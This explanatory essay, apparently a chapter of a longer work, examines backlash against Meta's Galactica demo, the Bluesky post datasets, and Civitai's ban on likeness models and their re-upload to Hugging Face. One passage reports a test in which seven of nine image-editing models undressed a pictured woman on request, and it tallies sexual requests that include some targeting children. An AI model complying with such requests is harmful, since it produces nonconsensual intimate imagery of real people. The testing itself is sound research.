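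Some complaints were about topics the demo would not cover. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, told his followers that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice. The filter Meta had added to prevent offensive output blocked entire subjects of research.

Galactica invented references because it had learned to predict the text of a citation in the same way as any other text, so it could join a real author's name to a likely title. Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had made this worse by raising the model's temperature for the demo. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the higher setting improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

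Meta's documentation, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, is still on Hugging Face and warns that false statements are especially likely on less cited scientific concepts. Experts who tested Galactica on their own specialities were therefore likely to find its weakest areas. Their examples can't be used to estimate how often it was wrong overall, but scientists would have wanted to use it on those same subjects.

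Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that better accuracy would not have solved the problem. She said a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text, and so has no access to truth.

### What Meta took down

Meta withdrew only the demo. In a statement, the team thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now" but that the models remained available to researchers. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also approvingly shared a message that blamed Marcus and people like him for the loss of a useful demo.

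Gelman pointed out that Meta, not Marcus, had decided to take the demo down, and that companies should expect criticism of what they publish. He would have preferred Meta to put the demo back so that more people could try it. Many of the published complaints about Galactica did not ask for a takedown.

The code and weights stayed online. In 2026 anyone can still download the largest version from Hugging Face under a licence that forbids commercial use, and the page shows 701 downloads in a month. By contrast, Hugging Face had blocked the weights of GPT-4chan. The largest Galactica model has 120 billion parameters and takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so few people could run it at home, but the smaller versions need much less. Someone determined to mass-produce fake papers could therefore still use Galactica. The takedown mainly affected people who would have asked questions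 on the website and believed the answers.

Meta said it was worried about those people. Joelle Pineau, then its vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company removed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". The criticism is therefore a documented cause of the withdrawal. It may not be the only one, since Taylor told Lambert that there was more to the story that would astonish people, but that he wasn't sure he could discuss it.

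### Distrust of Meta

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, discussed the dispute in a letter published in The Batch issue *Artists Rebel Against AI, One Weird Trick Beats Go Model*. He admired the technical work but wished it had been assessed more thoroughly before the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also wanted "less vitriol toward researchers who are trying to do their best".

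Ng thought that part of the disagreement came from widespread distrust of Meta, whose social networks had contributed to polarisation and disinformation. He thought a lesser-known or more trusted company would probably have had more leeway. Stability AI, for example, had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and, he wrote, faced little criticism. He did not think this was necessarily unfair, because a company's record matters and a large company can get many more people to use a new product.

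The comparison with Stable Diffusion is weaker than it looks. The same issue of The Batch reported that artists were angry about the model's ability to imitate their styles, so it did have critics, though many were outside AI research. Image generators also aren't presented as sources of facts, so a fantastical picture can be what the user wanted, whereas a scientist can't use an invented reference.

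### Why ChatGPT survived

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 13 days after Meta took down the Galactica demo. Like Galactica, ChatGPT produced fluent falsehoods, and OpenAI admitted in its announcement that this would be hard to fix. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

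Researchers did object to some uses of ChatGPT. The International Conference on Machine Learning soon banned papers containing text generated by such models, and Springer Nature said it would not credit ChatGPT as an author. But these rules restricted the model's users, and OpenAI kept it online.

The two releases may have been received differently because of what each company promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced ChatGPT as "an early demo" with "a lot of limitations", in posts reproduced by Willison (2025). Meta had promised references and encyclopedia articles. In coverage reposted by World Culture Pictorial, the biologist Carl Bergstrom traced Galactica's problems to its presentation as a place to get facts. Pineau disagreed, recalling a "low-key release" of a research project and saying that people had wrongly expected a product. Her account is hard to reconcile with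 LeCun's tweet about complete papers. But Meta warned users about errors, so a lack of disclaimers does not explain the reaction.

The audience probably mattered too. Meta offered Galactica to scientists, who routinely check references and could quickly find mistakes in their own fields. People asked ChatGPT for poems, jokes, code and advice, and for some of these it is fine to make things up. The Decoder pointed out a weakness in the scientists' position at the time: if Galactica disappeared, researchers might use general models that were even less accurate about science. ChatGPT, a general model, came out soon afterwards, though nobody has shown that it was less accurate than Galactica.

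A more technical explanation is that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. Galactica had no such training. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), Taylor admitted that his overstretched team had released "a base model without checks". RLHF makes a model better at following requests and avoiding offensive replies. But ChatGPT has continued to make errors, which supports LeCun's argument in January 2023 that RLHF "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes" (reported by Digital Trends).

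Taylor doubted that RLHF would have saved Galactica and gave more credit to ChatGPT's chat format. Galactica worked best when a user typed the heading of a document for it to continue, so its output typically looked like a published article. A false statement is probably more alarming in that form than in a conversation, though this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested on the two models.

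Taylor agreed with Ng about reputation. He told Lambert that people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election, and that the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with "less reputational baggage". LeCun made a commercial version of the argument in a tweet quoted by Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*, writing that established companies releasing flawed demos "have less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups". Both men had a reason to prefer these explanations to one that blamed Galactica, but Ng reached a similar view from outside the company. Meta's recent record didn't help either. In August 2022 it had released BlenderBot, a chatbot that made offensive and untrue statements, and it had also dissolved its Responsible Innovation team that year.

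OpenAI could draw criticism too, as it had when it withheld GPT-2. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before it had much chance to win regular users. The company had little to lose by doing so because language models were not yet a priority for its leaders. They were OpenAI's main business, and a million users in five days gave it a strong reason to continue. The two launches differed in so many ways that it is impossible to say how much each difference mattered. The promises and the audience best explain why scientists were so angry about Galactica's errors, though Meta's reputation and its other businesses better explain why it withdrew the model.

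### LLaMA and the access form

The clearest effect of the criticism was to stop a second Galactica release, which most of the critics had never heard of. Thomas Scialom, one of the model's authors, said on the podcast Latent Space that the team had built a version that followed instructions, for use in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Users could ask it to find a citation or swap two columns of a table. It was working inside Overleaf, but because of the backlash, Meta never opened it to the public.

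The criticism also changed how Meta released its next major language model, LLaMA, which it gave only to approved applicants in February 2023. When someone asked LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form, he said that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and predicted it would "destroy the fabric of society". This is unusually direct evidence that disapproval led a company to choose a more cautious release. But Meta's legal and policy teams had their own reasons for caution, as they feared that misuse of an open model would bring blame and attract regulators.

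The restriction lasted about a week before someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta had approved about 4,000 outside researchers, and any of them could pass on a copy. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^4,000, or about 98%. The form could make Meta look more careful and keep out casual users for a few days, but it could not keep weights shared with so many people private for long.

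No statement by the Galactica team or Meta's research leaders establishes that the leak persuaded Meta to drop the restriction for Llama 2 that July. Competition is a better documented influence. Scialom recalled that after ChatGPT, Meta's leaders wanted a similar product as soon as possible, and that Llama 2 became one of the company's main priorities. LeCun had also long argued that outside developers would improve Meta's technology faster if it was open.

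Meta kept some of the caution when preparing its later models. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica had no guide to responsible use, "which we've learned to do", and that Meta had applied its lessons to the next generation of models. The unreleased Overleaf version had been Meta's first project to collect human feedback for RLHF, and Scialom went on to lead RLHF for Llama 2. The experience probably helped, but ChatGPT's success would have pushed Meta towards RLHF anyway.

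Meta kept publishing weights, including those of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Soon afterwards, Taylor told Lambert that Meta now had "a really good reputation" because people appreciated its open work. Researchers' approval had become a reason for the company to release its models.

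## The Bluesky posts dataset and its larger copies, 2024

In 2022, Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model uploaded by an outsider, after people objected to it. In November 2024, people objected to a dataset from one of the company's own employees, Daniel van Strien, who had collected a million posts from the social network Bluesky. He removed the data within about a day, but other people then published much larger collections, some to mock those who had complained.

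Bluesky works much like X (formerly Twitter), with posts of up to 300 characters, but it is unusually open. It broadcasts every public post through a live feed called the firehose, and anyone can write a program to save posts from it. Many people were moving to Bluesky from X that month, including artists who hoped to keep their work away from AI developers. Bluesky had told users that it did not train generative AI on their posts, but it could not promise that others wouldn't.

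### From November 26 to December 3

Van Strien, whose job title was machine learning librarian, announced the dataset on Bluesky at 13:50 UTC on November 26. 404 Media's *Someone Made a Dataset of One Million Bluesky Posts* (2024) quotes him describing it as "perfect to experiment with using ML for Bluesky". Each entry gave a post's text and time, its author's identifier and any post it replied to. In the dataset's documentation, *1 Million Bluesky Posts*, van Strien suggested using it to study content moderation or to train and test language models. He ruled out building bots, impersonating people and extracting personal information. But a tool for finding users in the data by their identifiers soon appeared, according to Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face*.

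Hundreds of people replied angrily. Yan, in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, describes death threats, accusations of theft and calls for legal action. Yan says van Strien took the data down within 12 hours. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) dates the removal and apology to November 27. Van Strien wrote that he had wanted to support tool development but had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". He left the dataset's page up, without the data, so that people could discuss the matter.

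The first of the new datasets appeared within 24 hours. By December 3, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* had reported one with almost 300 million posts and at least six others besides those it described individually.

| Posts | Uploader | Stated purpose | Last known status on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Alpin Dale | Research uses copied from van Strien, and "for you to have fun :)" | Online about three months later, with 197 likes |
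| 8 million | Alim Maasoglu | A large sample for researchers and developers | Online about four months later, with 3 likes |
| 20 million | Not reported | Not reported | Online in the days after the dispute |
| 298 million | An anonymous user | None, but told objectors not to post | Online on December 3, 2024 |
| 30, 40 and 50 million | Aranym | Not reported | All three online in April 2025 |

Bluesky suspended Dale after he advertised his dataset there, then restored his account. Another user posted a backup copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. Another dataset, arimalabs' *2.3-million-bluesky-posts*, was still available about five months after its upload. It is unclear how long the datasets of 20 million and 298 million posts stayed online, or how many of the others are still available.

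Few download figures are available. The three collections by Aranym showed between 15 and 27 downloads each, though Hugging Face normally counts only downloads from the past month. Dale's dataset received far more likes than Maasoglu's, which was four times as large. Likes are a poor measure of use, but the difference suggests that people were more interested in the dispute than in the data.

### How the dispute multiplied the data

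Van Strien's project could be copied with an ordinary computer, whereas copying GPT-2 had required expensive computing. The file names in alpindale's *two-million-bluesky-posts* show that Dale collected his two million posts in about eight hours on November 27. The files total roughly 830 megabytes. Van Strien had named the software library he used, and Dale reused much of van Strien's documentation word for word.

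Many more people also learned from the objections that this was possible. 404 Media attributed the larger datasets to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Van Strien's announcement and apology spread widely and reached X through people who used both sites. This publicity increased *N*, the number of people in a position to act, in the formula for the unilateralist's curse. It probably also increased *p*, the chance that each of them would act, since annoying the objectors had become a reason to publish.

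The new uploaders had little need for the objectors' approval. The anonymous one wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a user protests and is told, "Then don't post." Dale's page drew 39 discussion threads, many of them complaints, which Dale may have enjoyed. Van Strien was the most vulnerable to criticism because he had published under his own name, worked for a company that employed ethics specialists, and wanted Bluesky's users to build things with the data. He was also the only uploader willing to negotiate with the objectors, and after removing the data he agreed that letting people choose whether to take part could be very valuable.

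The dispute may not have caused all the copies. Collecting 298 million posts from the live feed would have taken about seven weeks at Dale's rate, so the anonymous uploader had probably started earlier or downloaded old posts as well. Maasoglu described an ordinary research resource, which somebody might have built anyway as Bluesky grew. The evidence of a link to the dispute is strongest for Dale, who started the day after van Strien's announcement and copied his text. The effect of the removal also cannot be separated from that of the outcry, which might have attracted imitators even if van Strien had kept his dataset online.

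The original dataset was too small to matter much for AI training. A million posts of 300 characters would be about 75 million tokens at four characters per token, less than a thousandth of the text Meta used for Galactica. Even 298 million posts of that length would be about a fifth of Galactica's total, and most posts are shorter.

The privacy problem was more serious. When someone deletes a post from Bluesky, it stays in every dataset that already includes it, along with the author's identifier. Larger datasets expose more people to this problem. Advice to stop posting doesn't help people whose posts have already been collected.

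### Who objected

Most of the pressure came from Bluesky's users, whereas researchers had led the criticism of GPT-4chan and Galactica. Yan looked through the critics' accounts and found two distinct groups: artists, writers and musicians who opposed AI training, and people who posted adult material and might have worried about losing the ability to delete it. Together they made up only 10 to 20% of the critics he found, and most of the rest posted about everyday life.

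Van Strien's colleagues mostly agreed with the complaint. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, thanked Bluesky's users for raising the issue and wrote, "Let's make informed consent a real thing." A participant in the discussion on the dataset's page reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive, and Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist, had also called the upload a mistake. When someone asked Mitchell to deal with Dale's copy, she replied that she was trying to address as much as she could. Another participant complained that Delangue did not think the company should delete that copy.

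These colleagues spoke after the public had reacted, so it is hard to tell whether their opinion alone would have been enough. Van Strien's quick retreat fits the dread of public controversy that Kempner et al. found among scientists.

Yan, who works in machine learning, thought the reaction was excessive. He thought van Strien had good intentions and deserved credit for his openness, and pointed out that any competent practitioner could have built the same dataset. Users added many Hugging Face staff to blocklists, which let people mute or block whole groups of accounts. Yan made his own list of abusive anti-AI accounts, but one of the listed accounts shared it with about 20,000 followers, who began leaving hostile comments on his unrelated posts. Several practitioners told him they were now reluctant to use Bluesky. The blocking and threats hurt people who had nothing to do with the dataset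 and drove away some who might have discussed consent with its critics.

### Public posts and consent

In the discussion on the dataset's page, defenders of the upload argued that people who publish on an open network have no reason to expect that nobody will collect their posts. One wrote that archiving published material is how civilisation progresses. Another warned that if researchers did not build public datasets, companies would build private ones with less respect for users.

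The user tobiasdrundridge, who opened *Discussion about dataset removal*, accepted that anyone could obtain the posts but did not think this made it right to do so. He said he disliked being "treated like a resource" and that his objection had nothing to do with law or copyright. Others compared making the dataset to recording strangers' conversations in a public place. The comparison is imperfect because people write Bluesky posts for an audience, but a person can reasonably expect readers without agreeing to a permanent file of everything they write.

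Some critics also cited Bluesky's developer guidelines, under which a service must be able to delete content when its author asks. A service cannot delete posts from copies of a dataset that people have already downloaded. It was less clear whether European data protection law applied. The lawyer Neil Brown told 404 Media that handling Europeans' personal data does not automatically bring someone under the law, because its reach also depends on where the people involved are and how the data is processed. But he rejected the idea that anyone is free to take personal data once it is public.

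### The earlier dataset of 235 million posts

In *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, Failla and Rossetti (2024) had already published a dataset more than 200 times as large as van Strien's. It contained the posts of more than four million users, about 81% of all accounts at the time. X and Reddit had announced in 2023 that they would end free access to their data feeds, so researchers studying misinformation or polarisation needed another source.

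Failla and Rossetti replaced usernames with numbers, including in mentions. They removed links to the original posts, rounded times to the minute and did not collect profile pictures or biographies. They published the dataset on Zenodo, an archive for research data, with instructions for opting out.

These steps made it harder to look up a particular person but did not guarantee anonymity, because the dataset kept the full text of each post. Someone could search Bluesky for a distinctive sentence and find out who wrote it. The authors call their treatment of usernames "pseudo-anonymized". They did not ask for consent in advance, and people could opt out only if they knew the dataset existed.

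Privacy protection can therefore explain only part of the difference in reception. Failla and Rossetti addressed other researchers in an academic paper, while van Strien announced his dataset on Bluesky to the people whose posts he had taken, shortly after many of them had arrived from X. A researcher who wants to avoid trouble could copy the earlier project's safeguards, but could also draw the wrong lesson and simply not tell users.

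### Research after the dispute

Researchers continued to collect Bluesky posts in bulk. *PolitiSky24* (2025) describes a dataset of nearly 18.5 million posts and reposts from 8,561 accounts that discussed American politics. Its creators chose the accounts by monitoring political feeds from November 12 to November 27, 2024, the day van Strien apologised. They then gathered everything those users had ever posted, along with data on their followers and on who had liked their posts.

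In August 2025, another team took a 13-day snapshot of posts to test whether open-weight models could moderate them. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) notes that Bluesky's design lets anyone access all posts by known users. A newer collection on Hugging Face, usermodsky's *bskymoddata*, contains posts and images sorted by moderation label. It is gated, which gives the uploader the contact details of everyone who downloads the data but gives the people whose posts are included no say.

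### Bluesky's consent signals

During the dispute, Bluesky said it was exploring ways for users to express consent. In March 2025, it proposed "user intents", settings that would let people allow or refuse four uses of their data: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archives, and bridges to other social networks. According to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*, some users took the plan as a sign that the company was giving in to AI developers. Jay Graber, Bluesky's chief executive, replied that these developers were already collecting posts, because everything on Bluesky "is public like a website is public".

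Bluesky modelled the proposal on robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may collect, and compliance would be voluntary. Molly White, who writes about technology, considered it a good proposal but noted that it relied on data collectors wanting to be "good actors". A setting like this could have guided van Strien, who said he should have let people decide, but the anonymous uploader would probably have ignored it.

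The default would also matter because most people never change default settings. Bluesky proposed to leave each preference undefined until the user set it. Connected Places observed that this leaves the decision to whoever wants the data. A developer could treat an unset preference as permission, which is close to the situation users had complained about.

Bluesky left user intents out of both its *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* and its *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)*. Outside developers continued the work. In 2026, ngerakines proposed separate choices for training a model, looking up posts while a model answers a question, imitating a user's style, and indexing posts for search. The proposal would also let users make exceptions for particular companies.

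Large AI companies have moved towards a similar signal for websites. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour a shared robots.txt instruction against training. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic announced similar plans. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the instruction to years of disputes between publishers and companies that crawl the web, so the Bluesky affair deserves little credit for it. Website operators, rather than the people who post on their sites, choose whether to use the instruction, and hobbyists have not promised to follow it.

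Bluesky's priority is now posts that are not public. In August 2026, it opened a test version of a system for sharing posts only with chosen people, which would keep them out of the firehose. On November 12, dholms.xyz (2026) announced in *Atproto spaces alpha updates* what he expected to be the last major change to the system.

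## Models of real people banned from Civitai and re-uploaded to Hugging Face

In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai banned every model made to depict a real person. Journalists and academics had criticised these models since 2023, but Civitai acted only when it was losing its ability to take card payments. Some users then copied thousands of the models to Hugging Face.

A likeness model is an image model tuned to depict a particular real person. Most are adapters, which are small add-ons to an open-weight image generator such as Stable Diffusion, rather than complete models. The maker trains the adapter on pictures of one person, and the generator can then draw that person in scenes that never happened.

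The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the generator's own weights unchanged. If one layer of the generator is a *d* × *d* grid of weights, LoRA adds the product of a *d* × *r* grid and an *r* × *d* grid, where *r* is much smaller than *d*. The maker trains only the 2*dr* numbers in these two grids, which is 16,000 numbers instead of a million if *d* is 1,000 and *r* is 8. Hobbyists can therefore make adapters on home computers, and the files are small enough to copy by the thousand.

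People can use likeness models for fan art or to mock politicians. But a substantial share of Civitai's traffic came from people who wanted pornography, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. They could combine a model of a celebrity with another made for explicit images, so a likeness model used for pornography could look harmless on its own page.

Civitai users could also reward makers by offering bounties for a model of a specific person and tipping its maker in Buzz, the site's currency. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Tips averaged only about four cents per model, so recognition from other users may have mattered more than money. That recognition competed with researchers' disapproval of the same work.

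### Deepfakes on Demand

*Deepfakes on Demand*, by the Oxford Internet Institute researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that nearly all of these aimed to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded the models about 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 times each. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image generator. In December 2024 alone, users added almost 2,400 models.

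The models came from 2,804 accounts, but a few accounts uploaded a large share of them. One uploaded 975 models, while about half uploaded only one.

Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Forty-six were of film and television performers, 25 of musicians, 14 of people who appear in adult content and 13 of internet personalities. The tag did not guarantee fame, as one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

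Hawkins and his colleagues then compared Civitai with Hugging Face. They searched both sites for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluded rarely used ones, and classified the remaining 15,349 by hand based on their names and descriptions.

| Likeness models among those examined | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux variants | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

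About 96% of the likeness models in this sample depicted women. None of the Hugging Face model pages the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures, so they inferred the models' purpose from their labels. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but far fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). These figures can't show how many people used the models for pornography, because Civitai forbade sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders good reason to avoid explicit tags.

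Wagner and Cetinic, of the University of Zurich, reached a similar total with a different method. They counted 33,804 adapters with Civitai's "person of interest" label in January 2025, about 15% of all adapters on the site. They then used three language models to identify the person each one depicted, and kept a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This produced 8,243 different people, most often actors. The method could recognise only people with a public record, so it missed private individuals, who may be least able to get pictures removed.

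### Criticism from 2023 and the loss of a payment processor

404 Media reported in 2023 that many pornographic models on Civitai were trained on images scraped from Reddit without consent, including amateurs' pictures of themselves. Academics criticised the site the same year. Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", and people could ask the site to remove their likeness. But the rules applied to images on the site, not to what users made after downloading a model, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest example pictures.

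Civitai was able to enforce its rules more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Such material is illegal, whereas a model of an adult actress was generally legal.

In spring 2025, Civitai stopped letting users earn money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the wider set of changes to pressure from payment processors, though Civitai also mentioned scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public. Public criticism therefore deserves some credit for this partial reform.

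The payment processor was not satisfied. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, customers would not be able to buy Buzz or new memberships by credit card from May 23. In its *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, Civitai announced it would remove all models and images of real people, even those suitable for children. It called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the removals that week.

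404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also blamed stricter regulation, citing the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. It covers images rather than the models that make them, so it does not explain why Civitai also removed inoffensive models of politicians. The payment partners' demand better explains why the ban was so broad and so hurried.

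The journalists may still have contributed indirectly by influencing payment companies, which could cut off Civitai's income and did not want to be connected with nonconsensual pornography. 404 Media lists its own reporting among the pressures on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic observe that in its announcement, Civitai mainly presented the ban as a matter of compliance rather than admitting an ethical problem. Disapproval from researchers and reporters since 2023 had not been enough alone to get the models removed.

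### How many models survived

Users began saving models in early May, when Civitai first indicated that payment pressure would force it to change its policies. They organised on Discord and worked faster after the ban. Civitai unintentionally helped them by letting the original uploaders access their models for a short time before deleting them.

In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* compared the copies with Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, well above the January count, but uploads had been growing fast, and the two counts may have covered different types of model.

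The copies on Hugging Face had meaningless names, such as "Test model", and their pages did not identify the person depicted. The archivists ran a separate website that matched the deleted models to their copies. Using the Zurich list, the reporter found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about 10% of the recorded deletions.

The real number of surviving models must be higher, because the reporter searched only one site and people in the Discord group were still finding and uploading more. Copies also remained on the computers of people who had downloaded the models before the ban. The number of deletions is a minimum too, so the proportion that survived could be below 10%. If Civitai had deleted 60,000 models, the same 5,000 copies would be about 8%. But the uncounted copies probably matter more, because users had downloaded the average celebrity model hundreds of times.

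A tenth of the models could also meet much more than a tenth of the demand if the archivists saved popular models first. In the Oxford study, the 100 most downloaded models were 0.3% of the total but accounted for almost 10% of downloads. 404 Media did not report how often people downloaded the copies.

Even so, the ban made access harder. Someone browsing Hugging Face could not find a copy by searching for a celebrity's name and had to know about the archive already. Civitai had provided previews, tips and rankings in one place, and its ban removed these rewards for making new models. At the December 2024 rate, users would have added almost 29,000 models in the following year. Some makers probably published elsewhere, but if many stopped, the ban may have prevented more models than it deleted.

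Each model also makes pictures of a different person, so the ban helps a woman if nobody saved the model of her, even if copies of thousands of others survive. It helps much less if someone did save it, because one copy can produce any number of pictures.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) found a similar trade-off when two banned Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, moved to their own websites. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but r/The_Donald members who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. The Civitai archivists may likewise be a smaller and more committed group, though nobody has measured this. The comparison is limited because a saved model, unlike a forum, works just as well after its community has gone.

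A few sites still have considerable influence over this material. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a few models produced a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos, and that variants of these models spread mostly through a few platforms, including Civitai. Critics of the re-uploads therefore focused on Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face's partial removals

Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan within days of criticism in 2022. In July 2025, it did not answer 404 Media's repeated requests for comment on the re-uploaded models.

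Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content created without explicit consent, but it was less clear whether this covered a model that could also make ordinary portraits. Hawkins and colleagues quote another rule, against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover nearly all models of real people. However, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned such models.

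A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* accused the company of betraying its stated ethics. In 2024, Hugging Face's Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in Teen Vogue. Transformer found dozens of models on the site whose names showed they were for making pornography of female celebrities. One was for making sexual content of an actress with a teenage appearance.

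Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report it. She did not say whether staff were themselves looking for these models. Transformer sent the company links. By July 24, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models, and the most prolific uploaders kept their accounts.

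Hugging Face staff could have searched for the deleted models themselves, in addition to relying on reports. The Zurich list included each deleted model's hash, the kind of digital fingerprint LAION had used to find known abuse images. Searching for files with the same hashes would have missed altered files but found exact copies, even if they had been renamed.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of those accounts still existed. Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content, including the model of the actress. Another user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Hugging Face had not replied by publication.

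The likeness models were numerous and disguised, while GPT-4chan was a single famous file. Complaints about the likeness models came mostly from journalists, whereas GPT-4chan's critics included many researchers. These differences may explain some of the delay in 2025, but they don't explain why models stayed up after Transformer had sent links to them.

### Tools that need only one photograph

On July 28, 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation of image-editing tools on Hugging Face Spaces, which hosts demos that run in a web browser. Many of these tools can alter a photograph of anyone, so a user doesn't need a likeness model of that person. A ban on likeness models would leave this simpler means of abuse available.

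The researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or picture. The researchers then tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plainly worded request to undress her, and seven complied.

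Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests for a week but always returned an error message. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model, whose answers the researchers partly checked by hand, classified 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all submissions) were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases. The researchers classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, as targeting a child.

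Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, whereas the most downloaded models on Civitai had mostly depicted celebrities. The researchers could not tell how many of the other pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. The results are strong evidence of demand, but its exact share is less certain because the figure may not represent all image editing on Hugging Face. ChatGPT and Gemini accept innocent requests but usually refuse to undress anyone, so people they turn away may be overrepresented. Some people may also have reworded a request after getting the error message.

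### From journalists to governments

WIRED reported that Hugging Face did not answer many of its questions about moderation. The company removed some pages promoting undressing services after WIRED contacted it, though it was unclear whether the contact prompted the removals. Benjamin Shultz, a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people remained on Hugging Face. The company's policy, which critics quoted that July, still prohibited sexual content made without consent, and neither WIRED nor Transformer reported a new rule for models of real people.

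Two days after the investigation, Senator Maggie Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face. She noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards used by some developers, but had said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. She asked for details by August 20, including how many tools the company had removed.

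Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a system. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and identified those that could produce nonconsensual intimate images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could test each tool before promoting it and require safeguards from developers whose tools fail. This would likely take less work than inspecting every request, which the prototype does not prove the company could do.

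Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Nvidia still agreed to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion on September 3, as announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A year earlier, Transformer had put the company's value at more than $4.5 billion.

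Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI systems for making nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may place systems on the market only with adequate technical safeguards against creating such material. This could apply to many of the image-editing tools on Hugging Face, even if their developers never intended them for undressing people. It is less clear how far the ban makes the platform responsible for tools that users upload. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) had already raised the concern that a ban aimed at apps would miss the tools on sites like Hugging Face.

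## Grok 4 and the missing safety report, 2025 to 2026

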